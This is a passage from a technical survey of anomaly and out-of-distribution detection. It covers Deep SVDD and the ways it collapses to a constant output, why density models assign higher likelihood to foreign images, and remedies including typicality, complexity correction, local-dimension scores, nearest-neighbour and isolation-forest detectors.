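| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 93.5% | 63.3% |
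| Deep SVDD, simple loss | 94.8% | 64.8% |

The kernel density estimate adds up small Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training image. Like the one-class SVM, it worked on pixels reduced to their principal components. Learning the features therefore did not improve the average score on CIFAR-10, although Ruff and colleagues gave the one-class SVM some advantage by using a tenth of the test images to choose its kernel width. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, barely above chance. The pixel methods did best on deer, frogs and trucks, whose pictures share an overall layout or colouring, such as a street below a sky.

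Ruff and colleagues also trained detectors on 780 pictures of stop signs and tested them on 270 more, plus 20 that they had altered to fool a classifier. Deep SVDD reached 80.3%, the autoencoder 79.1% and the one-class SVM 67.5%. With so few altered signs, the gap between Deep SVDD and the autoencoder is well within the variation between training runs. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later detectors built on pretrained features do far better on photographs.

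### Three routes to collapse

Deep SVDD has a trivial solution, as do the networks trained to output zero. If the network maps every input to $c$, the data term and the radius are both zero, but every input gets the same score. Ruff and colleagues proved that three design choices allow this solution.

If training chooses $c$, it can set all the weights to zero, so that the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every input, and set $c=c_0$. The distance from every output to $c$ is then zero, and so is the weight decay. Fixing $c$ in advance doesn't prevent this if $c$ happens to equal $c_0$. In a network without biases that uses ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, $c_0$ is the zero vector, so $c$ must be nonzero.

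Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted inputs, allow collapse for any fixed $c$ within the network's range. If the last layer computes $Wh+b$, training can set $W=0$ and $b=c$. A bias in an earlier layer also allows collapse. If that layer's weights are zero, it outputs the same constant for every input, which the later layers can map to $c$.

Bounded activation functions can imitate a bias. The sigmoid, for example, approaches 1 for large inputs. Suppose some feature lies between 0.5 and 2 for every training image. A weight of 20 raises it to at least 10, and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995. The unit then outputs almost exactly 1 for every image, and the next layer can scale that output into a constant. The ReLU has no upper bound, and its lower bound of zero is useless as a bias.

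Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all biases and used a variant of the ReLU. The proofs show that the forbidden designs allow a trivial solution, but other designs can allow one too, because the data can also supply a constant. For example, if preprocessing gives every image the same average brightness, a layer that adds up all the pixels has the same output for every image, including novel ones, even without a bias. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) also objects that the restrictions limit what the network can express. It proposes an invertible network instead, like the volume-preserving ones described earlier.

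### Training against anomalies, real or synthetic

Another way to prevent collapse is to train the network to separate the normal data from other examples. *DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) generates these examples during training. It assumes that normal data lies on a low-dimensional manifold, so a short step away from a normal point usually leaves the manifold. For example, a step of length 1 straight outward or inward from the ring of radius 5 ends at radius 6 or 4. For each training point, DROCC searches within a set range of distances for the point that the network scores as most normal, and trains the network to reject it. A network with a constant output would give the training point and the point found by the search the same score, and so incur a large loss.

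Goyal and colleagues reported that DROCC improved on the best earlier methods by up to 20%. In *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reran DROCC on CIFAR-10. It averaged 69.6%, about five points above Deep SVDD's published result, scoring 20 points higher on aeroplanes but 12 points lower on trucks. A search distance that is too short produces "anomalies" that are really normal, and one that is too long leaves the boundary loose. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) applied DROCC to particle collisions and used known signals to choose its settings and stabilise the results, which a developer without examples of anomalies could not do.

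A few real anomalies can serve the same purpose. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced Deep SAD, which keeps Deep SVDD's loss for unlabelled data and adds a term $\eta/\lVert\phi(\tilde x;W)-c\rVert^2$ for each labelled anomaly $\tilde x$. This term grows without limit as the anomaly's output approaches $c$, so mapping every input to $c$ no longer minimises the loss. Like Deep SVDD, Deep SAD still excludes biases and bounded activations. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) argues that Deep SAD's strength comes mainly from its autoencoder pretraining, and reports better results in almost all domains with a method based on variational autoencoders, which model the data's distribution.

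*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) develops a statistical procedure for inputs that Deep SVDD or Deep SAD has already flagged. It uses the fact that a trained ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along any line through the input space, the score is quadratic on each piece, so the flagged points on that line form a finite set of computable intervals.

A March 2026 method, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, uses two spheres with the same centre. Normal points should fall inside the smaller one and labelled anomalies outside the larger one. Let $d^2$ be a point's squared distance from the centre, $r$ the squared radius of the smaller sphere and $r+g$ that of the larger. For $m$ normal points and $k$ anomalies, and leaving out weight decay, the loss is

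$$r-\nu g+\frac{1}{\nu_1 m}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max(0,\ d^2-r)+\frac{1}{\nu_2 k}\sum_{\text{anomalies}}\max(0,\ r+g-d^2).$$

If every input is mapped to the centre, the lowest possible loss is zero, with both spheres shrunk to a point. If the normal points are mapped to the centre and the anomalies stay a squared distance $g$ away, the loss is $-\nu g$, which is lower. Collapse is therefore no longer the optimum, so the centre can safely be learned as well. In the training data, the fraction of normal points outside the smaller sphere is less than $(\nu+1)\nu_1$, and the fraction of anomalies inside the larger one is less than $\nu\nu_2$.

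Yang and colleagues report these average AUROCs:

| Detector | Trains on real anomalies | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | no | 92.5% | 64.0% |
| Deep SVDD | no | 90.3% | 64.8% |
| DROCC | no | 84.3% | 73.8% |
| Older sphere method with a margin | yes | 86.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-sphere network | yes | 96.5% | 83.4% |

The gain over Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 is almost 19 points, but the two methods solve different problems. The two-sphere network trained on 5,000 normal images and a tenth of the images from the other nine classes, which gave it about 4,500 labelled anomalies from the same classes it later had to reject. With that many labelled anomalies, an ordinary two-class classifier is the natural baseline, but the comparison does not include one. The comparison also does not test how well the method rejects kinds of anomaly that were absent from training.

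### Keeping some spread in the outputs

Collapse also makes a network's outputs stop varying, and a penalty can discourage this without anomalous training examples. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) tests two penalties. One applies when the variance of the outputs within a training batch becomes too small, and the other uses random noise and a classification loss. The variance penalty was easier to control, but the noise-based one generally led to better anomaly detection. Each improved on standard Deep SVDD in most of the experiments.

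A variance penalty acts only on the normal data. It ensures that outputs vary among normal images, but a detector needs outputs that differ between normal and anomalous images. A network could satisfy the penalty by amplifying some irrelevant difference among the training images.

Zhang and colleagues control the spread of the network's outputs directly, by transforming them to be uncorrelated and equally spread out. This is close to the correction in the Mahalanobis distance. A network with several outputs cannot meet this condition if it gives the same answer for every input.

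They then argue that a sphere is the wrong shape. Suppose the network has 128 outputs, as Ruff and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did, and that each varies independently around $c$ with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance from $c$ is then 128, so a typical point lies about 11.3 away. Zhang and colleagues use a known inequality for this case, in $D$ dimensions and for any $t\ge0$:

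$$P\Big(\lVert z-c\rVert\ \ge\ \sqrt{D-2\sqrt{Dt}}\Big)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-t}.$$

With $D=128$ and $t=3$, at least 95% of the points are more than 9.4 from the centre, so the normal data forms a thin shell around an empty middle. An anomaly at the centre gets the lowest possible score, as the centre of the ring did under the Mahalanobis distance.

Their remedy is to accept only points between an inner radius $r_{\min}$ and an outer radius $r_{\max}$. A point at distance $d$ from the centre scores $(d-r_{\max})(d-r_{\min})$. With radii of 10 and 13, a point at 11.5 scores −2.25, a point at 14 scores 4, and a point at the centre scores 130.

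On CIFAR-10, the rescaled outputs averaged 76.6% with a single sphere and 77.7% with the shell, so most of the improvement over Deep SVDD's 64.8% did not depend on the shell. The shell helped much more in one test on ER_MD, a collection of graphs, where it raised the AUROC from 51.8% to 73.5%. Zhang and colleagues also argue that removing the inner ball makes the accepted region more compact, but the effect is small in high dimensions, where that ball has almost no volume. By their own calculation, with 50 outputs and an inner radius 90% as long as the outer one, the training data becomes only about 1% denser. The shell helps when anomalies land near the centre, and there is reason to think some will.

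### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often approach a constant as its inputs move away from the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible response to a CIFAR-10 image: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Without the image, the best predictions are the average reward of −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for declining. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, the network's predictions moved towards these values. They found the same pattern in eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

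They argue that this happens because the later layers respond to only a few directions in feature space, and unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside the subspace these directions span. The signal from such an input shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best constant prediction.

The finding suggests a problem for one-class detectors, although none of these networks was one. If the training target is $c$ for every input, the best constant output is $c$. The outputs for unfamiliar inputs would then drift toward $c$, where the anomaly score is lowest, and the detector would rate the inputs least like the training data as the most normal.

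Whether this follows depends on how the network produces $c$. Take a network with one output and $c=10$. Part of the output comes from the biases and the rest from the input, with a variation of up to 0.3 among normal inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar input's contribution shrinks to a third of its usual size:

| From the biases | From a normal input | Highest normal score | From an unfamiliar input | Unfamiliar score |
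|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 ± 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 ± 0.1 | at most 0.01 |
| 8 | 2 ± 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.1 | about 1.8 |
| 0 | 10 ± 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.33 ± 0.1 | about 44 |

This problem arises only when the biases supply practically all of $c$. Shrinking the input's contribution then removes the variation that gives normal inputs their scores, so the unfamiliar input ranks as more normal than they do. If the input supplies even a fifth of $c$, the same shrinkage makes the unfamiliar input rank as more anomalous.

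Deep SVDD without biases corresponds to the bottom row. Its outputs shrink towards zero, and $c$ is not zero, so the rules that Ruff and colleagues adopted to prevent collapse also make drift a sign of novelty. This is partly supported by Kang and colleagues' proof that in deep ReLU networks without biases, the output becomes small for inputs outside a narrow set of directions, though the proof is for two-class classifiers. Ruff and colleagues' own networks fit the bottom row less neatly because they used batch normalization, which at test time subtracts a stored average in each layer and so puts constants back into the network.

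Detectors that allow biases again are more vulnerable to collapsing to a constant output, although some of the repairs change which constant minimises the loss. With Deep SAD's loss, $n$ unlabelled inputs and $m$ anomalies, the best constant lies at a squared distance of $\sqrt{\eta m/n}$ from $c$. Zhang and colleagues' shell would flag an input mapped to the centre. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) avoids a constant target because its network learns how each input should move to reach a common point, and that movement differs between inputs.

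Outputs also don't always drift toward the constant. Handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved its outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted as expected on blurred faces but gave higher ages for faces with speckled noise, perhaps because it responded to rough texture as it would to wrinkles. A developer can test a one-class detector on blank images, blurred images and noise. If these score lower than held-out normal images, the detector has the problem in the top row of the table.

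## Density models: treating the improbable as novel

A density model goes further than a one-class classifier by ranking every input from most to least probable. Under one assumption about where OOD inputs fall, no detector can produce a better ranking.

### When low density is the best possible score

Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the density of in-distribution inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ that of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a detector catches the most OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate if it ranks inputs by

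$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

This ranking therefore also has the highest possible AUROC. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider OOD inputs distributed uniformly over the region where training data can occur. Then $p_{\text{out}}$ is a constant $c$ and $r(x) = c/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is largest where the training density is lowest, so ranking by low density is optimal.

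Suppose inputs fall into three regions of equal size, which hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the in-distribution data. If a third of the OOD inputs fall into each region, treating rarer regions as more anomalous gives an AUROC of 70%, the highest of any ranking. If all the OOD inputs fall into the most common region, the same ranking gives 35%, which is worse than chance. Järve and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows nothing about the OOD inputs can reasonably assume they are distributed uniformly, though what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates that describe them.

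### How a model supplies a density

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size. Training makes the latent vectors of the training data follow a standard Gaussian, whose density $p_z$ has a simple formula. The density of $x$ also depends on how much $f$ stretches the space around it. In one dimension, the change-of-variables formula is

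$$p(x) = p_z\big(f(x)\big)\,\lvert f'(x)\rvert.$$

Take $f(x) = \ln x$, for positive inputs:

| Input $x$ | Latent value $z$ | Gaussian density at $z$ | Slope of $f$ | Density at $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.24 | 2.72 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The input 1 lands on the peak of the Gaussian, but 0.37 has a higher density because $f$ is steeper there.

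In higher dimensions, the determinant of the Jacobian replaces the slope:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert.$$

The last term, the volume term, is always zero in NL-Invs, which preserves volume. In most flows, a coupling layer can scale its input as well as shift it, so the volume term varies between inputs. Training maximises the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training data.

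A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. With a single Gaussian, ranking by low density is the same as ranking by Mahalanobis distance. A mixture of two Gaussians solves the earlier problem of the two round clusters, because its density at the midpoint is about 134,000 times lower than at either centre.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. At each noise level, its network estimates the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. These estimates define a smooth path from any input to a point in Gaussian noise. The log density of the input is the log density of that end point plus a term for how much the space around the path stretches, which is a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. Flow matching, a related method, trains a network to output the velocity along such a path directly.

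### Foreign images with higher densities

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on one image dataset and measured the density it assigned to each image in another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

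The flow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers from SVHN. An image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density of a typical house number around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.96 on new pictures of clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

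Two other kinds of density model failed in the same way. Averaging five flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the highest densities, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 6.3% for a flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 6.4% for a diffusion model. They also pointed out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it should if their densities are so high.

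### Competing explanations

Even a perfect density model can fail this way. Suppose the training data follows a standard Gaussian, and the OOD inputs follow one with the same mean but half the standard deviation. The OOD inputs tend to be closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Ranking by low density gives an AUROC of 30% in one dimension, 20% in two and practically zero in 3,072 dimensions.

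Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in much this way, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For flows with a constant volume term, they derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the network's weights. They confirmed that such a flow does give house numbers the higher density, and that fading images towards grey raises their density. The formula does not cover ordinary flows. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers had a slightly lower density in the latent space, but the volume term was large enough to make their overall density higher.

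In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attributed the problem to the mismatch between where density is high and where samples fall. Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from the peak, in the thin shell described earlier, which is called the typical set. Their test flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. For a single input, the score is $\lvert -\log p(x) - H\rvert$, where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ on the training data. This score would easily detect the OOD inputs in the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example.

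Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to the simplicity of the foreign images. A density model is also a compression scheme that gives shorter codes to inputs with higher density, and almost any such scheme gives smooth images short codes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrà and colleagues simplified random noise step by step, by averaging neighbouring pixels, to show that likelihood rises with simplicity.

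Later evidence supports this explanation over the one based on the typical set. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) sorted a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers by density. Simple pictures with constant backgrounds had the highest densities. Several came from CIFAR-10 itself, and the typicality test wrongly ranked them as the most anomalous.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that density models fail because they estimate the true density badly. Kamkari and colleagues object that density also fails to separate out-of-distribution images from images the model itself generates, which follow the model's own distribution by construction.

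Kamkari and colleagues' own explanation is that a region can have a high density but a tiny volume, and so a negligible probability. Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians. The first is shaped like a disc, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The second is shaped like a needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two. If the needle has weight $\delta$, the ratio of the two peak densities is

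$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{disc})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the density at the centre of the needle is 100 times higher, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from the needle. Removing one more dimension from the needle would multiply the density ratio by another million. This explains why the model never generates house numbers, and why only data simpler than the training data causes the failure.

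It also narrows the disagreement about estimation error. If CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, their true density is zero, so a model that assigns them a high density is still wrong. But training does little to correct this error, because giving a narrow region around them one ten-thousandth of the probability lowers the log density of each training image by only about 0.0001.

The example does not explain why the needle should lie where the house numbers are, so Kamkari and colleagues draw on 2020 work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues. Both groups found that convolutional flows respond mainly to local patterns, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. House numbers share these patterns with photographs of animals and vehicles, so training on one raises the density the model assigns to the other.

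### Repairs and what they require

One fix is to use a likelihood ratio, which subtracts an input's log density under a second model from its log density under the first. The second model should capture only background and low-level patterns, so that the difference reflects the content. This second model needs data from outside the training distribution. Ren and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2019, used distorted copies of the training data, so the developer must guess a suitable distortion.

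Serrà and colleagues' correction replaces the second model with an ordinary image compressor. If $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with the first term also in bits per dimension. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 photograph compresses to 5 bits and a house number to 3. With the average densities from Glow, their scores are 3.46 − 5 = −1.54 and 2.39 − 3 = −0.61, so the house number is now the more anomalous. The correction needs no foreign data, but it does need a compressor that suits the kind of data.

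Kamkari and colleagues keep the density and add an estimate of the local dimension, the number of directions in which the model's data varies around a given input. For a flow, they count the latent directions in which a small step changes the image by more than a cut-off calibrated on the training data. They classify an input as OOD if either its density or its local dimension is too low.

Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, made the link between dimension and probability more rigorous. They proved that doubling the radius of a very small ball around a data point multiplies the ball's probability by about $2^d$, where $d$ is the local dimension, even when the data lies on a curved manifold. A newer method estimates $d$ from a diffusion model, and they extended the proof behind it to curved manifolds.

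Kamkari and colleagues compared the repairs using the same trained flows. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Score | Needs besides the training data | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | nothing | 7.3% | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | distorted data | 66.6% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
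| Complexity correction | a compressor | 93.9% | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Density and local dimension | nothing | 95.1% | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |

The last column shows that the ratio and the complexity correction both do worse than the plain density on pairs where the plain density works. Testing only on the difficult pairs would not reveal this. A developer would therefore need to know whether the foreign data is simpler or more complex than the training data before choosing either method.

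The bottom row somewhat overstates the detector's performance. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate with many different pairs, and Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC from the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires OOD examples, although fitting the detector does not.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) adapts the likelihood ratio to diffusion models, where image complexity matters most at low noise levels. Kamkari and colleagues' version of this method had an AUROC of 82.9% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 32.6% when the datasets were swapped.

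### Testing the latent vector

Bomatter and colleagues use the latent vector instead of the density. If an image belongs to the training distribution, the 3,072 entries of its latent vector should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian density is not enough to check this, because it depends only on the vector's length. A vector that alternates between 1 and −1 has a typical length, but its entries don't look like independent Gaussian draws.

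Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), applies two tests. The first compares the distribution of the vector's entries with a Gaussian. The second checks for repeating patterns in the vector's frequency spectrum. Each result is ranked against those from held-out in-distribution images, and the higher rank is the anomaly score. The developer can set the false-alarm rate in advance without OOD data.

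SITN was compared with other repairs using flow-matching models. DoSE checks whether the density, the latent density and the volume term all have usual values. WAIC trains five models and penalises disagreement between them.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 10.5% | 49.6% | 98.0% | 17.9% |
| Typicality | 79.0% | 42.1% | 95.4% | 65.6% |
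| DoSE | 80.2% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Complexity correction | 78.2% | 61.5% | 72.9% | 7.7% |
| WAIC | 33.2% | 45.0% | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| SITN | 94.6% | 67.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Typicality, which flags densities that are too high or too low, fails on CelebA because the faces have densities similar to those of CIFAR-10 images. The comparison leaves out local dimension, which Bomatter and colleagues consider to take too much computation for models of this size.

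SITN can miss OOD images because passing both of its tests is necessary but not sufficient for an image to be in-distribution. It also gives high scores to ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large patches of constant background, because those patches remain visible in the latent vectors.

The same problem appears outside images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on recordings of brain activity and altered new recordings in several ways. When they filtered out frequencies above 15 Hz, which makes the signal smoother, density alone had an AUROC of 1.6%, compared with 97.5% for typicality and 99.0% for SITN. When they shuffled the channels, which leaves each signal as complex as before, density alone reached 82.3%. The complexity explanation predicts this difference. SITN did worst when they removed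 frequencies below 2 Hz, with an AUROC of 60.4%.

### Densities of features

If local pixel patterns cause the failure, a density model of deep features should avoid it. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features of ImageNet photographs, without class labels, in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025). With features from ViT-B, a vision transformer, the model averaged an AUROC of 95.2% over four OOD datasets, compared with 92.9% for the length of the residual and 92.5% for the distance to stored training examples.

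Ding and colleagues found ViT-B the most favourable of their six supervised backbones. Over the other five, the density model averaged 84.3%, the residual 86.5% and the nearest-neighbour distance 88.1%. They suggest that convolutional networks do worse because they have more features, which makes the density harder to estimate.

Järve and colleagues' results cast doubt on this explanation. They modelled the features of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 512 features, fewer than ViT-B's 768. On CIFAR-10, their density model reached 87.3% on the near OOD group and 91.7% on the far group, a few points behind the best other methods. With 200 ImageNet classes, it reached only 52.2% and 63.8%, while the best other methods reached 83.7% and 93.9%.

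A plain Gaussian that left out the relations between features did better than the diffusion model on these 200 classes, scoring 70.9% and 77.2%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained, which would make this an estimation error. On CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model worked well, the same Gaussian did much worse. The optimality argument therefore offers little assurance in practice, because it assumes the true density and a developer has only an estimate.

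### Why the failure is rare on tables

Density models work much better on tables of measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tables of ADBench, a public benchmark. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus the anomalies. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, and the next best detector had 83.6%. The flow's only score below 50% was 46.5%, on a table of yeast protein measurements.

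Kim and colleagues count a failure only if most of the other detectors beat the flow, each by more than a set margin. In their main analysis the margin was at least 30 points, but no detector beat the flow by more than 17 points on any table, so no table could have counted as a failure. They found that the conclusion held with margins as small as 0.2 points. Still, the flow's below-chance score on one table in 47 is clearer evidence, because it does not depend on which detectors it is compared with. They also chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on the same tables, which a developer without labelled anomalies could not do.

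They give two reasons for the difference from images, beginning with the number of dimensions. For a perfect model of the normal data $P$ and anomalies from $Q$, the difference in average log density is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\Vert P) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is higher for more varied data, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. The anomalies have the higher average density when the entropy of the normal data exceeds theirs by more than $D_{\text{KL}}$. If the features are independent and contribute equally, the gap in average density grows in proportion to the number of features, as in the example of the two Gaussians.

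To test this on images, Kim and colleagues reduced them to progressively fewer independent components. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. That is still below the 50% expected by chance, so the number of dimensions can explain only part of the failure.

Their second reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated that the number of dimensions the data really occupy was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image datasets, and 39% to 81% of the number of columns for four tables. A third possibility is that the anomalies in these tables are seldom simpler than the normal rows, in which case the formula would give the normal rows the higher average density in any number of dimensions.

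## Nearest neighbours, isolation forests and prediction error

A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the training examples, whereas a Gaussian, a sphere or a trained density model summarises them in a fixed number of parameters.

### Distance to stored examples

With $z$ for the new input's feature vector and $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th closest stored vector, the anomaly score is

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

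*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applies this score to a classifier's last-layer features. The method scales every vector to length 1 because distances between the raw features worked poorly. $k$ is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

The score is also a rough density estimate. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the input contains $k$ training points, so a large radius means a low density. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the score does not assume that the features of each class are Gaussian, an assumption that Sun and colleagues tested statistically and rejected. It still assumes that a given distance counts equally in every direction and in every part of the space.

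The main drawback of nearest-neighbour methods is memory use. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 GB at four bytes per number, while a covariance matrix for the same features takes 17 MB. An exhaustive search also compares each new input with every stored vector. Approximate search is much faster, and Sun and colleagues cite software that takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

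Detectors for industrial defects compare small patches, so they store far more vectors per image. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses PatchCore, which extracts 784 patch vectors from each image, or about 200,000 for a typical category. PatchCore keeps a subset chosen so that no training patch is far from a stored one, and *StructCore* (2026) gives 1% and 10% as typical subset sizes. This selection favours unusual patches, so a scratch in the training images is likely to stay in the memory and make similar scratches look normal. The human-in-the-loop detector reduces the influence of any single stored patch by averaging the distances to the nine closest ones.

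In high dimensions, a few stored points can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, including OOD ones. Yang and colleagues, who developed CORE, suggest that this effect, called hubness, is a reason the neighbour score did worse than chance on their ImageNet vision transformer. The architecture alone cannot explain the failure, because Ding and colleagues' neighbour score did well on a similar transformer.

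### Random cuts

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a random feature and splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this within each part until every training point is alone. A new input follows the same cuts down to a leaf, and its depth is the number of cuts it passes through. Anomalies should have a small average depth $\bar h(x)$ over many trees. The usual score is $2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$, where $c(n)$ depends only on the number of training points and so does not affect the ranking.

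Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average depth for a single feature. Let the training values in ascending order be $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $w_j$ be the gap between $x_j$ and the next value up. Then

$$\bar h(x_i) = \sum_{j<i}\frac{w_j}{x_i-x_j} + \sum_{j>i}\frac{w_{j-1}}{x_j-x_i}.$$

The left sum counts the cuts that remove points below $x_i$, and the right sum counts those that remove points above it. Only one of the sums applies to a point at either end of the data, so it is easier to isolate than a point in the middle. The depth of a new value between two training values is a weighted average of their depths.

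### Where the scores disagree

This example has eight training points in two clusters along a thin horizontal line. Their first coordinates are ±3, ±4, ±5 and ±6. The second coordinate is 0.1 when the first is ±3 or ±5, and −0.1 when it is ±4 or ±6. The mean is (0, 0), and the standard deviations are 4.64 and 0.1. The table gives three scores for four new points, with $k=2$ for the neighbour score. The isolation depths use only the first coordinate so that the exact formula applies.

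| Point | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Isolation depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| (4.5, 0), inside a cluster | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| (0, 0), in the gap | 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| (4.5, 1), off the line | 10.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| (9, 0), beyond the end | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The gap point has the lowest Mahalanobis distance of all, which would make it the most normal point, but its neighbour score is higher than that of any training point. The point off the line breaks the tightest regularity in the data and has a Mahalanobis distance of 10, yet its neighbour score is within the range of the training points.

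The neighbour score also depends on $k$. Each cluster has four points, so with $k=5$ the fifth neighbour of (4.5, 0) is in the other cluster, 7.5 away. The fifth neighbour of the gap point is 5 away, so the gap point now looks more normal than the point inside a cluster.

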